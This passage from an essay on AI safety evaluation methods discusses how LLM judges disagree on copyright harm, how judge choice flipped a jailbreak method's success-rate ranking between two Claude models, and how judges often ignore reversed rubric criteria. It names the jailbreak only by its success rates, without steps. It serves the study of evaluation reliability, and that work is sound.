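Most of the instability probably comes from copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. The shared rubric defines harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, which is hard to apply to a reply that paraphrases a song or a book. Without a clear rule, the judge's strictness seems to have depended on incidental wording. Zhang had no human grades, so the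 experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

Changing the type of judge can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a test of one method for getting models to break their safety rules. The method's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

A judge can also respond too little to its rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the experimenters kept medical conversations and replies the same but reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for replies by Gemma and 32.2% for replies by LLaMA. The experimenters expected a flip every time, which is probably too strict, since a reply that mentions no dose fails both a criterion that requires the right dose and one that requires a wrong dose. Some of the reversed criteria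 may also have been faulty, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. Even so, rates this low suggest that the judge often graded the replies by a standard other than the stated criterion.

The correction for biased labels would also work for judges. If people graded a random sample of each model's replies, the corrected harmful rates would differ between grading prompts only by chance. The graders would first need a definition of harm in copyright cases, because without one they would probably disagree about the same replies.
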